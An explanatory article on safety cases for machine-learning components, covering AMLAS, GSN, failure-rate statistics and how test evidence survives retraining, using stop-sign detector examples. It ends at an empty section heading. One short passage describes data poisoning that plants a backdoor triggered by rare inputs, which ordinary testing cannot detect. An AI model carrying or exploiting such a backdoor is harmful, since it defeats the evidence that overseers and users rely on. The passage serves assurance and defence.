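# The frozen-model assumption in machine-learning assurance, and frontier models that keep changing

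## Safety cases, the machine-learning lifecycle and the assumption of a fixed model

A safety case is a document that sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and medical devices, usually before a major decision such as whether to license the system or put it into service. Researchers have since extended the method to components that learn their behaviour from data, and more recently to the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and software agents.

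Much of the safety evidence for a learned component comes from tests on one trained model. The frozen-model assumption is that the model in use is the same as the one tested, or close enough that the test results still apply. This is fairly easy to ensure for a sign detector that a manufacturer installs in a car and replaces only at a planned service, but much harder for a frontier model, because its developer updates it, its customers train it further, and the software around it gives it new tools and memory.

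### What goes into a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance used to mean following design rules for the product. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not make developers look at the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, as quoted by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), asks for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" for safety. It also has the developer specify the use and environment that the case covers, which ties the conclusion to those circumstances.

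The basic parts of a safety case are claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report. The argument is the reasoning for why those facts are enough to support the claim. A safety case also has a context, which is the conditions under which the claim holds, and assumptions, which the author takes as true without backing them up.

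*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, the University of York's method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. It gives the example of a self-driving car with a camera and a learned detector that looks for stop signs in each video frame. The safety engineers start with the vehicle, before considering the detector. They ask how many missed stop signs per thousand miles would be acceptable, judged against a careful and competent human driver. They also ask how many signs the car will encounter in that distance, how many frames of each sign the camera will deliver, and how far away the car must detect a sign to stop comfortably, given its top speed and the worst braking to expect on a bad road.

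The detector must therefore correctly detect any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where the sign is within 80 metres. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, because needless stops cause rear-end collisions, and the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. These requirements come from a worked example, not a real car, but they illustrate how much vehicle engineering goes into setting a number that looks like a plain accuracy score.

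Engineers usually draw such an argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club. GSN has six core elements, shown here with entries adapted from the stop-sign example.

| GSN element | Symbol | Stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
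| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The detector finds stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres |
| Strategy (a step of reasoning) | Parallelogram | Argue from test results, and from the fitness of the test images |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | Results on images that the development team never used |
| Context | Rounded box | British roads; this car, with this camera and these brakes |
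| Assumption | Oval marked A | The vehicle's hazard analysis found the right requirements |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why 95% per frame is enough for the car to stop in time |

One kind of arrow shows which elements support which goals, and another attaches context, assumptions and justifications. Under the SCSC standard, a context or assumption attached to a goal applies to the entire argument below that goal without having to be repeated. This rule has large consequences for any system that changes. If the context "this camera" at the top of the diagram no longer holds, everything below that relied on it is in question, including boxes that don't mention a camera.

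Drawing an argument this way makes its reasoning easier to challenge. It does not make the argument true, as the standard states explicitly. Buhl and colleagues cite critics who think safety cases in general give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate case is very hard to write and a weak one is hard to spot in review. Buhl and colleagues add that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

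### Where the evidence comes from

A learned component is developed differently from ordinary software, which programmers write to a specification. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the process into four stages. In data management, the team collects and labels examples, and sets some aside for later testing. In model learning, it picks a type of model and trains it until the error is small. In model verification, it tests the model on examples the model has not seen, and sometimes proves properties of it mathematically; if the model fails, the team returns to an earlier stage. In model deployment, it builds the model into the larger system, monitors it and updates it. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of case studies, uses the same four stages. Updating belongs to the last stage, after verification has produced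 its evidence, so an updated model must go through the earlier stages again before the safety case covers it.

### Weights, prompts and scaffolds

A trained model is a very long calculation, defined by its architecture and its weights. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture determines how the calculation combines them. The developer of the sign detector trains it on images paired with correct labels, adjusting the weights until the model's answers come close to the labels. When training stops, the weights are saved in a file. Anyone who copies that file and the architecture has the same model, but changing even some of the weights produces, strictly speaking, a different one.

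Large language models get their weights through several rounds of training. In pretraining, which comes first and uses most of the data, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Post-training follows and shapes the model's behaviour and skills. A common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training adjusts the weights to favour the kind they prefer. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller data set, by the developer or somebody else, and it produces a derived model. The terms overlap, since much of a developer's post-training is fine-tuning. Pretraining, post-training and fine-tuning all matter for assurance because they change the weights.

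System prompts and scaffolds also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the service's operator puts before the user's messages. A scaffold is the software around the model, which gives it prompts, tools such as web search, a memory, and repeated attempts at a task. Lee and colleagues argue that prompts, tools and users' ways of working shape a model's behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess its safety apart from them.

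A frontier model is a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced models. Buhl and colleagues take this definition from the UK government and note that the term has critics. The definition is relative, so the set of frontier models changes as better models appear.

### What has to stay the same

Testing supports some claim *C* about the combination (*w*, *s*, *u*), where *w* is the model's weights, *s* is the system around the model and *u* is the setting of use. Months later, people rely on *C* for whatever is running then, which is (*w*′, *s*′, *u*′). In its narrow form, the frozen-model assumption is that *w*′ = *w*. Even if the weights are equal, relying on *C* also requires either that the system and setting match or a further argument that *C* still holds despite the differences.

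"Frozen-model assumption" is a descriptive label, not a standard term. The closest wording is from Lee and colleagues, who write of the assumption that an "assured configuration can be frozen post-certification". In AMLAS, the assumption appears as a limit on scope. Paterson and colleagues say that the method is mainly for components built by "off-line supervised learning", where training happens before use and on stored data, and that they have traditional models in mind more than large language models. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) criticise the assumption, arguing that certifying only a "pre-deployment snapshot" poorly suits systems whose models, surroundings and data all change.

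Older engineering also dealt with change. Lee and colleagues contrast AI with aircraft software, which they describe as frozen after certification. But Ashmore and colleagues compare updating a learned model to updating the aerospace industry's field-loadable software, which has checks for corrupted loads and for compatibility. In practice, then, "frozen" means frozen between controlled changes. Problems arise when changes come faster than anyone can repeat the tests, or when no one treats them as changes.

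Now take the stop-sign detector and alter one thing at a time.

Suppose the manufacturer changes the detector's weights by retraining it with more pictures of foggy roads, and its average score goes up. The old test report is still accurate, but it describes a model that is no longer in the car. The safety case's claim, reasoning and context may all be as sound as before, but it now lacks evidence about the current model. The higher average does not replace that evidence, because a model can improve in fog and get worse on half-hidden signs at dusk. Sometimes the weights change without retraining. Paterson and colleagues describe a detector developed with one software library and deployed with a lighter one, which stores the weights at lower precision to suit a small computer. Their solution is to repeat the verification on the hardware that will go into the vehicle.

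Changing the system around a model can break the safety argument even if every weight stays the same. If the car is fitted with a slower camera, for example, the detector gets fewer looks at the sign. At 30 miles an hour, the car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, which allows around 180 looks at 30 frames a second but only around 60 at ten. The detector may still be right in 95% of frames, but the engineers chose that figure with a certain number of looks in mind, so they can no longer infer from it that the car will stop in time. Longer braking distances would cause a similar problem, since the 80 metres came from an assumption about the brakes. This is why Ashmore and colleagues can say that exactly the same model may be fit for purpose in one system and unfit in another.

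Selling a car in a foggier region can undermine its safety case even if the car itself is unchanged. Paterson and colleagues require a sign detector to score at least 0.90 on mean average precision, a measure that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are right and how well it locates the signs. In their illustration, the score falls below 0.90 once fog passes 0.5 on an artificial scale. The argument that the detector copes with fog therefore assumes that fog stays below that level in normal driving. If this isn't true in the new region, the safety case describes the wrong operating conditions, although the test results are still accurate. Conditions can also change where the car is already in use. Ashmore and colleagues list changes in the environment and in people's behaviour, and describe behaviour that changes in response to the model as especially pernicious.

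A safety case can stop being valid without the system becoming dangerous. The retrained detector could well be safer than the old one, but its maker no longer has grounds for saying so. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a shift in the data a system receives, which need not make the system unsafe but may invalidate the tests used to set one of its alarm thresholds. They also argue that if an updated component still meets the requirements of the components around it, engineers may only have to redo the part of the safety case that concerns it.

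The same three-way split applies to a frontier model, though each part is larger and less clearly defined. Buhl and colleagues sketch the scope of a safety case for an imaginary one. The model has a trillion parameters, and its weights come from pretraining on web text with 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and fine-tuning from human feedback. The system includes an AI assistant that watches activity and flags suspected misuse to staff. The setting is open access for anyone with a free online account. Nobody can tabulate that setting the way an engineer tabulates levels of rain and glare, because users may bring the model almost any task. Buhl and colleagues also list better scaffolding, better prompting and additional training among the changes the safety argument has to allow for, so they do not expect the tested configuration to last.

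Companies and public bodies that build on a model they do not own face a further difficulty. A car maker decides when to retrain its detector, but Lee and colleagues point out that the provider of a proprietary language model may change it without notice to the organisations whose applications depend on it. Even if the owner of such an application keeps its own software, prompts and users the same, it may be relying on tests of a model that the provider has since replaced.

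## What lifecycle assurance methods establish, and about which model

When a supplier replaces a model, its customers still have the old safety evidence. Some of that evidence describes something other than the model, such as the training images or the surrounding software that catches errors, and may apply equally well to the new version. Sorting the evidence by what it describes helps show how much of the safety case still applies.

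For each of the four stages of the machine-learning lifecycle, the survey by Ashmore and colleagues lists the properties that a team should be able to demonstrate, which it calls desiderata. The 2021 journal version lists fourteen in total.

### What the evidence describes

In data management, data sets should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Pictures of German road signs are not relevant to a car for British roads. A complete data set covers the conditions the model will meet, including normal operation with a fly on the camera lens and failures elsewhere in the system, such as a cracked lens. Balance concerns the mix of data, such as the number of pictures of each sign. Accuracy concerns errors in measurement and labelling.

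Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe an unbalanced data set in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. DeepMind built a model to detect acute kidney failure, and 93.6% of the model's training data came from male patients. The imbalance is in the data set, so it is a problem for any model trained on it, whatever the model's weights.

In model learning, the trained model should be performant, robust, reusable and interpretable. "Performant" means that it scores well on suitable measures, and a score applies only to the weights that were tested. Some evidence of robustness is about the training process, such as the use of dropout, which ignores a different random part of the network at each training step so that the model does not depend too heavily on any one part. The rest comes from measuring the finished model on unusual inputs. Evidence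 of interpretability only partly carries over to a new model. If a decision tree is small enough for a person to read, another tree of the same size will be readable too, but it will need its own explanation.

The survey comes closest to applying one model's evidence to another in its discussion of reuse. Developers often use transfer learning, starting a new model from the weights of an old one. Ashmore and colleagues think this may let them reuse some assurance evidence too, as long as the assumptions behind it hold in the new setting. They warn that the new model can also inherit the old one's faults.

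The results of model verification should be comprehensive, contextually relevant and comprehensible. Much of the work of meeting these standards goes into designing the tests. For example, testing a car's vision in bad weather is more relevant than testing its response to altered image contrast, whichever detector the car uses. The test results, however, apply only to the detector that was tested. Mathematical proofs are also specific to one model. A typical proof shows that the model gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of a given input. The proof depends on the model's parameters, so it no longer applies once they change, even if its conclusion is still true.

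In deployment, the model should be fit for purpose, tolerable and adaptable. A model is tolerable if the wider system can cope with its occasional wrong outputs. One way to make a model tolerable is the Simplex architecture, in which a supervisor watches a "smart" controller that nobody can verify, and switches to a simpler safety controller when the smart one misbehaves. Engineers have verified both the supervisor and the safety controller, and their evidence remains valid after any change to the smart controller, provided that the supervisor also recognises any new kinds of misbehaviour the change brings. That condition is demanding, and Ashmore and colleagues say that designing a monitor that protects safety but leaves the model enough freedom to be useful is an open challenge.

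They do not themselves sort the desiderata by what survives a change of weights, but their definitions allow it.

| Stage | Desideratum | What the evidence describes | After the weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Relevant | The data and the intended setting | Holds for the same data in the same setting |
| Data | Complete | The data and the range of conditions | Holds for the same data in the same setting |
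| Data | Balanced | The mix within the data | Holds for the same data |
| Data | Accurate | Measurements and labels | Holds for the same data |
| Learning | Performant | One set of weights | Lost |
| Learning | Robust | The training process, and one set of weights | Process evidence holds if the team repeats the process; measurements are lost |
| Learning | Reusable | The weights, or some part of them | Holds only for parts that stay the same |
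| Learning | Interpretable | The type of model, and one set of weights | Holds for the type; explanations are lost |
| Verification | Comprehensive | The test plan, and results for one set of weights | The plan holds; results are lost |
| Verification | Contextually relevant | The link between tests and real conditions | Mostly holds |
| Verification | Comprehensible | The form of the report, and the faults of one set of weights | The form holds; diagnoses are lost |
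| Deployment | Fit for purpose | One set of weights in one system | Lost |
| Deployment | Tolerable | The surrounding system | Holds if the system can absorb the new errors |
| Deployment | Adaptable | The update process | Holds |

"Lost" here means that the evidence no longer supports the claim, not that the claim has become false.

Verification data can also become a weaker test as a model is updated, even if its labels remain accurate. Hawkins and colleagues insist that developers must not see this data, because they could then train a model that avoids the specific failures it reveals but still has the general weakness behind them. Repeated updates make this separation hard to maintain, because whenever developers learn enough about a failure to fix it, they also learn something about the data that will be used to test the next version.

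### Updating in the survey

In their 2019 preprint, Ashmore and colleagues already allow for new models to enter service through offline maintenance or through online learning, where the model keeps learning during use. The journal version includes "adaptable" as a desideratum because change is inevitable in software. They expect change to come faster with learned models, since a system in service can collect the data for training its successor.

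They list twelve methods for the deployment stage, but only two support updating: managing the update process and controlling how much the systems in a fleet differ from one another. To manage an update, an operator might park a self-driving car, with nobody inside and the doors locked, until the new model is in place. If the system cannot stop, it can run two identical channels and update one while the other stays live. These precautions make the process of replacing the model safe, but they don't establish whether the new model is as safe as the old one.

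Ashmore and colleagues suggest that the gap exists partly because few manufacturers, if any, had large numbers of autonomous systems in use at the time. More fundamentally, they think, updating a model with data collected in operation has no clear counterpart in software engineering, so there was little to borrow from that field. They describe the existing methods as scarce and typically unable to provide the assurance that safety-critical systems need. For online learning, they refer the reader back to the model learning stage, but none of the thirteen methods they list there is specific to learning in service.

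### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS grew out of this survey and turns the lifecycle into a six-stage procedure. At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument pattern, a GSN template with blanks for the details of a particular system. The completed patterns make up the safety case for the component.

In the first stage, scoping, the team describes the system, its surroundings and the component's role, and works out which safety requirements the component has to meet. In the second stage, the team translates these into terms that suit machine learning. For the stop-sign detector, the requirements about frames and metres become a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. The team must validate this translation, usually through expert review or simulation.

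The third stage produces data requirements, a log of how the team obtained its data, and three separate data sets. The developers train with the development data and choose between candidate models with the internal test data, and independent testers use the verification data. In Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example, the images come from Germany, so the team has to remove those with signs that don't apply on British roads. Too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones.

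The fourth stage produces the model, a log of the decisions behind it, and the internal test results. The team starts from the weights of a system in an autonomous truck and trains many candidates. Training is partly random, so every candidate is different, and more than one meets the safety requirements. The team picks one of these by weighing missed signs against false alarms.

A single team using one set of data ends up with many different models that all pass. Evidence that a new version had good data and careful training therefore cannot establish that it behaves like its predecessor.

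In the fifth stage, the independent testers run the chosen model on the verification data and record their results and the reasons for their choice of tests. The sixth stage puts the model into the vehicle. In the 2021 guidance, this stage produces a log of the errors to expect from the model and the results of testing the whole system in realistic scenarios, such as a roundabout or a red light.

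The frozen-model assumption enters AMLAS through the context of a claim in the second stage's pattern. Hawkins and colleagues give every artefact a letter, and the model is V. One of the pattern's main claims is that the model satisfies the machine-learning safety requirements, and its context is V and the three data sets. Under the GSN rule on context, everything below that claim is also about V, including the test results from the fifth stage.

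If the team replaces V with a new version, the descriptions of the car and the road still hold, as do the safety requirements and the accuracy of the labels. The results of internal testing, verification and integration testing describe the old model. The team also needs to review the error log again, because the team's predictions relied partly on those tests.

Hawkins and colleagues require the team to repeat the deployment stage every time it updates the component. That stage takes its model from the earlier stages, so a retrained model must also go through learning and verification again. The rule is sound but takes a lot of work, because AMLAS has no procedure for counting any of the checks the previous version passed toward the assurance of the new one.

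Some of the evidence can also go out of date while the weights stay the same. Paterson and colleagues report on a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Its deployment revealed a hazard that nobody had identified during design, in which the system correctly reports cancer but marks too little of the tissue. This discovery led to a re-evaluation of the original hazard analysis. They list as an open question how to monitor whether verification evidence remains valid through a system's life, and plan to extend AMLAS to continuous assurance.

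### Which kinds of learning AMLAS covers

AMLAS is mainly for off-line supervised learning, but Hawkins and colleagues said in 2021 that other kinds of machine learning might also benefit, particularly from the parts on safety requirements and data. Paterson and colleagues largely set large language models aside in a footnote to the 2025 journal paper, so an AMLAS safety case for a chatbot goes beyond what the designers of AMLAS have claimed for the method.

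*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends AMLAS to reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from a reward signal. A research team had already used AMLAS on a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. The paper's example is a small wheeled vehicle that must have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching its destination before its energy runs out, and must not spend more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

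The vehicle has no stored examples to learn from, because the situations it meets depend on what it does. Imrie and colleagues therefore replace the three data sets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. The standards for data then apply to whatever generates the vehicle's experience. A simulator, for instance, has to reproduce real-world dynamics accurately and cover the operating environment. The rest of the structure is much as before. The extension still assumes that learning has stopped before verification, and the same model is then deployed.

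### How much a clean test run proves

All of these methods give the team test results for one model. The team can use ordinary probability to work out fairly precisely how far those results generalize.

Suppose the engineers want to claim that their car misses no more than one stop sign in 10,000. They test it on *n* signs and it misses none. If the true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, then the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This gets smaller as *p* grows. The engineers can rule out, at the 95% level, any failure rate that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. The borderline case is

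(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the engineers need about 30,000 signs without a miss. With one miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and they need about 47,000 signs to support the same claim.

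The rule requires independent trials, and video frames are not independent. If fog hides a sign in one frame, it will probably hide it in the next. The engineers can film 30,000 frames in less than 17 minutes at 30 frames a second, but they have to count separate encounters with signs, not frames.

The trials must also be representative of normal driving. AMLAS verification data usually aren't, because Paterson and colleagues want them to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble. That is a good way to find faults, but a failure rate on such data is not the failure rate on the road. To estimate the road failure rate, the engineers need a second sample that matches real driving, or a way to correct for the difference.

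Even a representative sample bounds only the average failure rate. Paterson and colleagues describe the detector's surroundings by levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs, which gives 1,728 combinations. If 30,000 trials were spread evenly, each combination would get about 17. Seventeen trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about one in six. The car could therefore meet its overall target and still be dangerous in a particular combination of conditions, such as dusk, fog and overhanging branches.

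### Carrying the result to a new version

The engineers then retrain the detector. They want to keep their claim, but all 30,000 of their failure-free trials were on the old version.

Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the old version's failure rate and *p*<sub>1</sub> the new one's, for inputs from the same setting. Let ε be the share of inputs on which the two versions give different answers. The new version can only fail on an input if the old version failed on it too, or if the two versions differ there. So *p*<sub>1</sub> is at most *p*<sub>0</sub> + ε, and since the clean run bounds *p*<sub>0</sub> by 3/*n*,

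*p*<sub>1</sub> ≤ 3/*n* + ε.

If a model can give different answers to the same input, ε is the total variation distance between the two versions' answer distributions, averaged over inputs. For each input, this distance is the largest difference between the two versions in the probability of any set of answers. The answers that count as failures form one such set, so the average probability of failure cannot have risen by more than ε, and the inequality still holds.

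The original claim still holds only if ε is tiny. The last column of this table shows how many clean trials of the new version alone would support an equally strong claim.

| Change in behaviour, ε | Bound on the new failure rate | Equivalent number of new trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.0001 | 2 in 10,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.001 | 11 in 10,000 | 2,700 |
| 0.01 | 101 in 10,000 | 300 |

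If the two versions differ on just 1% of inputs, the bound is about a hundred times weaker, and the 30,000 old trials give about the same bound as 300 trials of the new version would. More testing of the old version would not help, because the bound can never be lower than ε. Even a very local change can weaken the bound. If the 1,728 combinations of conditions were all equally common, and the new version behaved differently in only one of them, ε could be almost 0.0006, which would make the bound nearly seven times the original.

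This is a worst case, because it assumes that every changed answer might be a failure, even though developers retrain models to improve them. But the worst case is close to what must happen when the old version rarely fails and each input has only one right answer, because the old version has few wrong answers to correct. Suppose the old version meets its claimed rate of 1 failure in 10,000, and the new version gives a different answer to 100 of those 10,000 inputs. The old answer was right for at least 99 of the 100, so the new version is wrong on at least 99.

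The objection is stronger where many different answers are acceptable. The new detector may harmlessly draw its box round a stop sign a few pixels to the left. With a chatbot, small differences in the probability of each word add up over a long answer, so ε for exact wording can come close to 1 even if both versions are equally safe. The bound is then correct but useless. Engineers can tighten it by comparing a coarser property than wording, such as whether an answer contains dangerous instructions. But the closer that property is to whether the answer is a failure, the closer they are to simply testing the new version.

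They also have to find out what ε is, and average scores aren't enough for that. Two detectors that are each right in 95% of frames may be wrong in different frames, and so disagree in as many as 10%. Knowing that the weights changed only slightly isn't enough either, unless somebody can show how much that can change the answers. The direct method is to run both versions on the same fresh inputs. If they agree on all of *m* inputs, the rule of three gives ε ≤ 3/*m*, so it takes 30,000 agreements to bound ε by 1 in 10,000. The total bound is then 2 in 10,000, and the confidence drops to 90%, because each bound has its own 5% chance of being wrong. This method saves labelling, since nobody needs to know the right answer to see that two answers match, but it doesn't save any trials.

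For a detector, it is often simpler to keep the 30,000 labelled test cases and run the new version on them. No evidence has to carry over from the old version, and the result is as good as the original, except that test data becomes less reliable with repeated use. The difficulty is greatest where tests are slow or expensive to repeat, as in clinical trials, or where recordings can't be used because the model's own actions determine what happens next.

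The vehicle that Imrie and colleagues describe is of this last kind. It starts with enough energy for 250 time steps. Suppose that at each step, wherever the vehicle is, the new version's choice of action differs from the old version's by at most 0.0001 in total variation. Over a whole mission, the difference can reach about 0.025, because one different turn puts the vehicle somewhere else, and every later step may then differ too.

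Finally, ε compares the two versions on inputs from the same setting. If the setting changes as well, the bound needs another term, δ, for the total variation distance between the old and new mix of inputs:

*p*<sub>1</sub> ≤ 3/*n* + ε + δ.

An attack is an extreme case of a change in setting. Ashmore and colleagues describe how malicious training data can give a model a backdoor that makes it behave as the attacker wishes on certain inputs. These inputs may be so rare in ordinary use that ε is practically zero. Once the attacker starts sending them, δ is close to 1, and clean trials on ordinary inputs, however many, provide no evidence of how the model will behave.

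To keep a strong claim after an update without repeating all the tests, engineers therefore need a specific reason to think that the changes in behaviour are harmless. The old results and a general impression that little has changed are not enough. Research on transfer assurance tries to provide such a reason for retrained models.

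## Methods for re-assuring a retrained model

A retrained model normally needs a complete new assessment, however small the change, because nobody can reliably predict how a change in the training data will alter a model. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) describes this as current practice, with the team working through the whole of AMLAS again and writing a new safety case.

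Picardi and colleagues want the work of re-assuring a model to be proportional to the size of the change. They were inspired by transfer learning, which can keep large parts of an image-recognition network fixed and retrain only some of its layers. Transfer assurance would likewise keep part of the safety case and re-assess the rest.

### Transfer assurance

In the first stage, initial development, the team follows AMLAS as usual, then searches the finished safety case for conditions that would invalidate the argument if they changed. For each one, it tries to build a monitor that will raise an alarm, called a response trigger.

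Picardi and colleagues give the example of a vehicle's object classifier, whose safety case bases risk on how much harm a wrong classification does and how often the vehicle encounters the object. The classifier's accuracy in verification is 0.87, and the team's assumptions about the surroundings imply one encounter every 10 hours. If the classifier gets 13% of encounters wrong, it makes a mistake about once every 77 hours. If the vehicle starts encountering the object every hour, mistakes come about every 8 hours, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed. The monitor therefore counts how often the classifier reports the object and triggers a response if the rate shifts.

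When a vehicle is in service, there is usually nobody to check the model's answers, so many monitors rely on indirect signs of error. If a car detects a 30 mph sign but satellite positioning shows that the car is on a British motorway, the detection is probably false. A pedestrian who vanishes between two video frames also suggests a fault in the detector.

Change analysis begins when a monitor triggers a response or a developer wants to improve the model. Picardi and colleagues expect people who know the safety case, not software, to work out what the change affects and record their reasoning. Sometimes the team leaves the model unchanged and restricts the vehicle, for example by keeping it out of the places where the problem arose, then narrows the safety case to match. If the model needs retraining, the team plans the retraining and the new assurance work together so that as much of the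 old evidence as possible remains usable.

In redevelopment, the team retrains the model and repeats only some of AMLAS. If the team has discovered a new subclass of object, for example, it collects a small set of new images and relabels some old ones, and it has to justify both. Picardi and colleagues think the team may not need to repeat the assurance work on the historic data or on the "frozen" parts of the model. The team then revises the monitors and puts the new model into service.

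In the classifier example, the rate of one encounter per 10 hours depends on the vehicle's surroundings, so it still applies after retraining. The accuracy of 0.87 applies only to the old weights, so the new version needs its own tests. The monitor also needs attention because it counts the classifier's reports rather than the objects themselves. A new version that reports the object more readily will raise the count even if nothing on the road has changed.

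If a team freezes a network's early layers and retrains the rest, it still has to verify the new model as a whole. The frozen layers compute the same features from each image, but the retrained layers use those features differently, so the answer for any image can change, and the failure rate can change with it. The team can reasonably skip a second check of the old labels.

Transfer assurance is a proposal, and the 2023 paper does not include a trial measuring how much work it saves. Picardi and colleagues say that no guidance exists on whether to respond to a weakness by collecting data, labelling subclasses or restricting the vehicle's use. They consider only offline retraining and had no strategy yet for partial assurance of models that learn incrementally.

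### Searching the safety case for affected evidence

Change analysis relies on people noticing every part of the safety case that a change affects, which is difficult when the safety case is large. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) try to automate some of the search for affected parts. Their example is a driverless factory vehicle with a camera-based emergency brake. If the manufacturer moves it to a factory where the corridors are narrower or the vehicle has to go faster, the old safety argument may no longer hold.

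Cheng and colleagues label each piece of evidence and each assumption with tags such as "braking distance" or "false positive", and store them in a database. An engineer who changes the brakes can search for the relevant tags and see the affected parts of the safety case highlighted. Where possible, Cheng and colleagues also express the evidence as a formula or measured quantity, so a computer can check whether it still holds.

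One such formula supports the claim that false alarms are a nuisance but not a danger. Under this formula, a vehicle that stops for an object that isn't there cannot be hit from behind if the vehicle following it keeps at least its own maximum braking distance. If the new factory has heavier vehicles that take longer to stop, the engineers can find the formula by searching for "braking distance" and check whether those vehicles will keep far enough back.

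This formula covers any false alarm, whichever weights produced it, so it can remain valid when the detector is retrained. Evidence about missed objects, however, comes from testing a particular model. Engineers can use the tags to find that evidence after retraining, but the tags can't make it apply to the new version.

If every piece of evidence still holds after a change, Cheng and colleagues let engineers stop after updating the numbers in the safety case. They add in a footnote that repeating some of the tests may still be worthwhile because the argument may have gaps. If some evidence fails, the engineers can try to repair it, perhaps by collecting more data. Some changes require people to develop a new argument. For example, a detector that labels each pixel makes different kinds of mistakes from one that draws boxes around objects.

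Cheng and colleagues built a prototype but did not report how often its searches miss something. The miss rate matters because an engineer may take an empty result to mean that a change is harmless, when somebody forgot a tag. Other methods return too much. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes one that follows recorded links between the system and its safety case, then relies on people to discard the false positives.

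Once the engineers have found the affected evidence, they have to replace it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes that software automatically rerun the checks that need few resources and that people review the complex or high-impact claims. Lee and colleagues suggest comparing each new version with the previous one through regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to find anything that has got worse. They want each result dated and linked to earlier versions, so that nobody mistakes an old result for a current one.

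### Contracts between components

A search works better if the system has clear boundaries that limit how far a change can spread. Zheng and colleagues propose drawing these boundaries with contracts. A component's contract states what it assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees about its outputs. A detector's contract might guarantee that in daylight, with a clean lens, it places every pedestrian within half a metre of their true position. Engineers then verify the route planner assuming that this guarantee holds. If they retrain the detector and it still meets the contract, they don't have to verify the planner again.

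The new detector's outputs must also mean the same as before. Suppose that the old version was right nine times in ten when it reported 90% confidence, and the new version is right only seven times in ten. The output format is unchanged, but a planner that relies on the confidence figure will now take more risk than its designers intended. Any step that converts the detector's output into another form must also preserve its meaning. If that step turns "probably a pedestrian" into "a pedestrian", or drops uncertain cases altogether, the planner can work correctly and still act on a wrong description of the scene. Zheng and colleagues warn that changing this kind of boundary between components may invalidate several downstream claims.

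With a contract, engineers may not have to re-test the planner, but they still have to show that the new version of the detector meets its guarantee. A single average is a poor way to state that guarantee. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operating conditions into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and keep a separate guarantee for each. They update these guarantees with data from testing and use. If the vehicle assigns a situation 80% probability, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure there, and the remaining 0.2 counts toward the other possible situations.

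They tried this with an object detector trained on driving images. In the test images, it found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, which gives an overall rate of 0.653. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 and missed 17. With *r* successes and *s* failures, and no prior reason to expect either, CUBICS estimates the success rate as

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2),

which here is 6/24, or 0.25. It also records an uncertainty of 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2), which is 0.083 for the foggy images and only 0.0005 for clear daylight, where the detector had 4,242 people to find. The overall figure of 0.653 hides both the poor result in fog and the small number of images behind it.

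After retraining, engineers can keep such a contract's record of how often the vehicle meets fog, which depends on the roads, but they need to start counting successes again because the old success rates describe the old model. CUBICS does not restart the count automatically, because it gives every past observation equal weight. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce overconfident guarantees when performance drifts.

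The effect could be large. In clear daylight, the detector found 2,758 of the 4,242 people, or 65%. Suppose a retrained version finds only 45%. After it is tested on another 1,000 people, combining the old and new results would still give an estimate of 61%. Herd and colleagues tested contracts for single components and left chains of contracts to future work. Zheng and colleagues likewise say that re-assuring a system one module at a time needs stronger theory.

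### Whether a change to one network can be local

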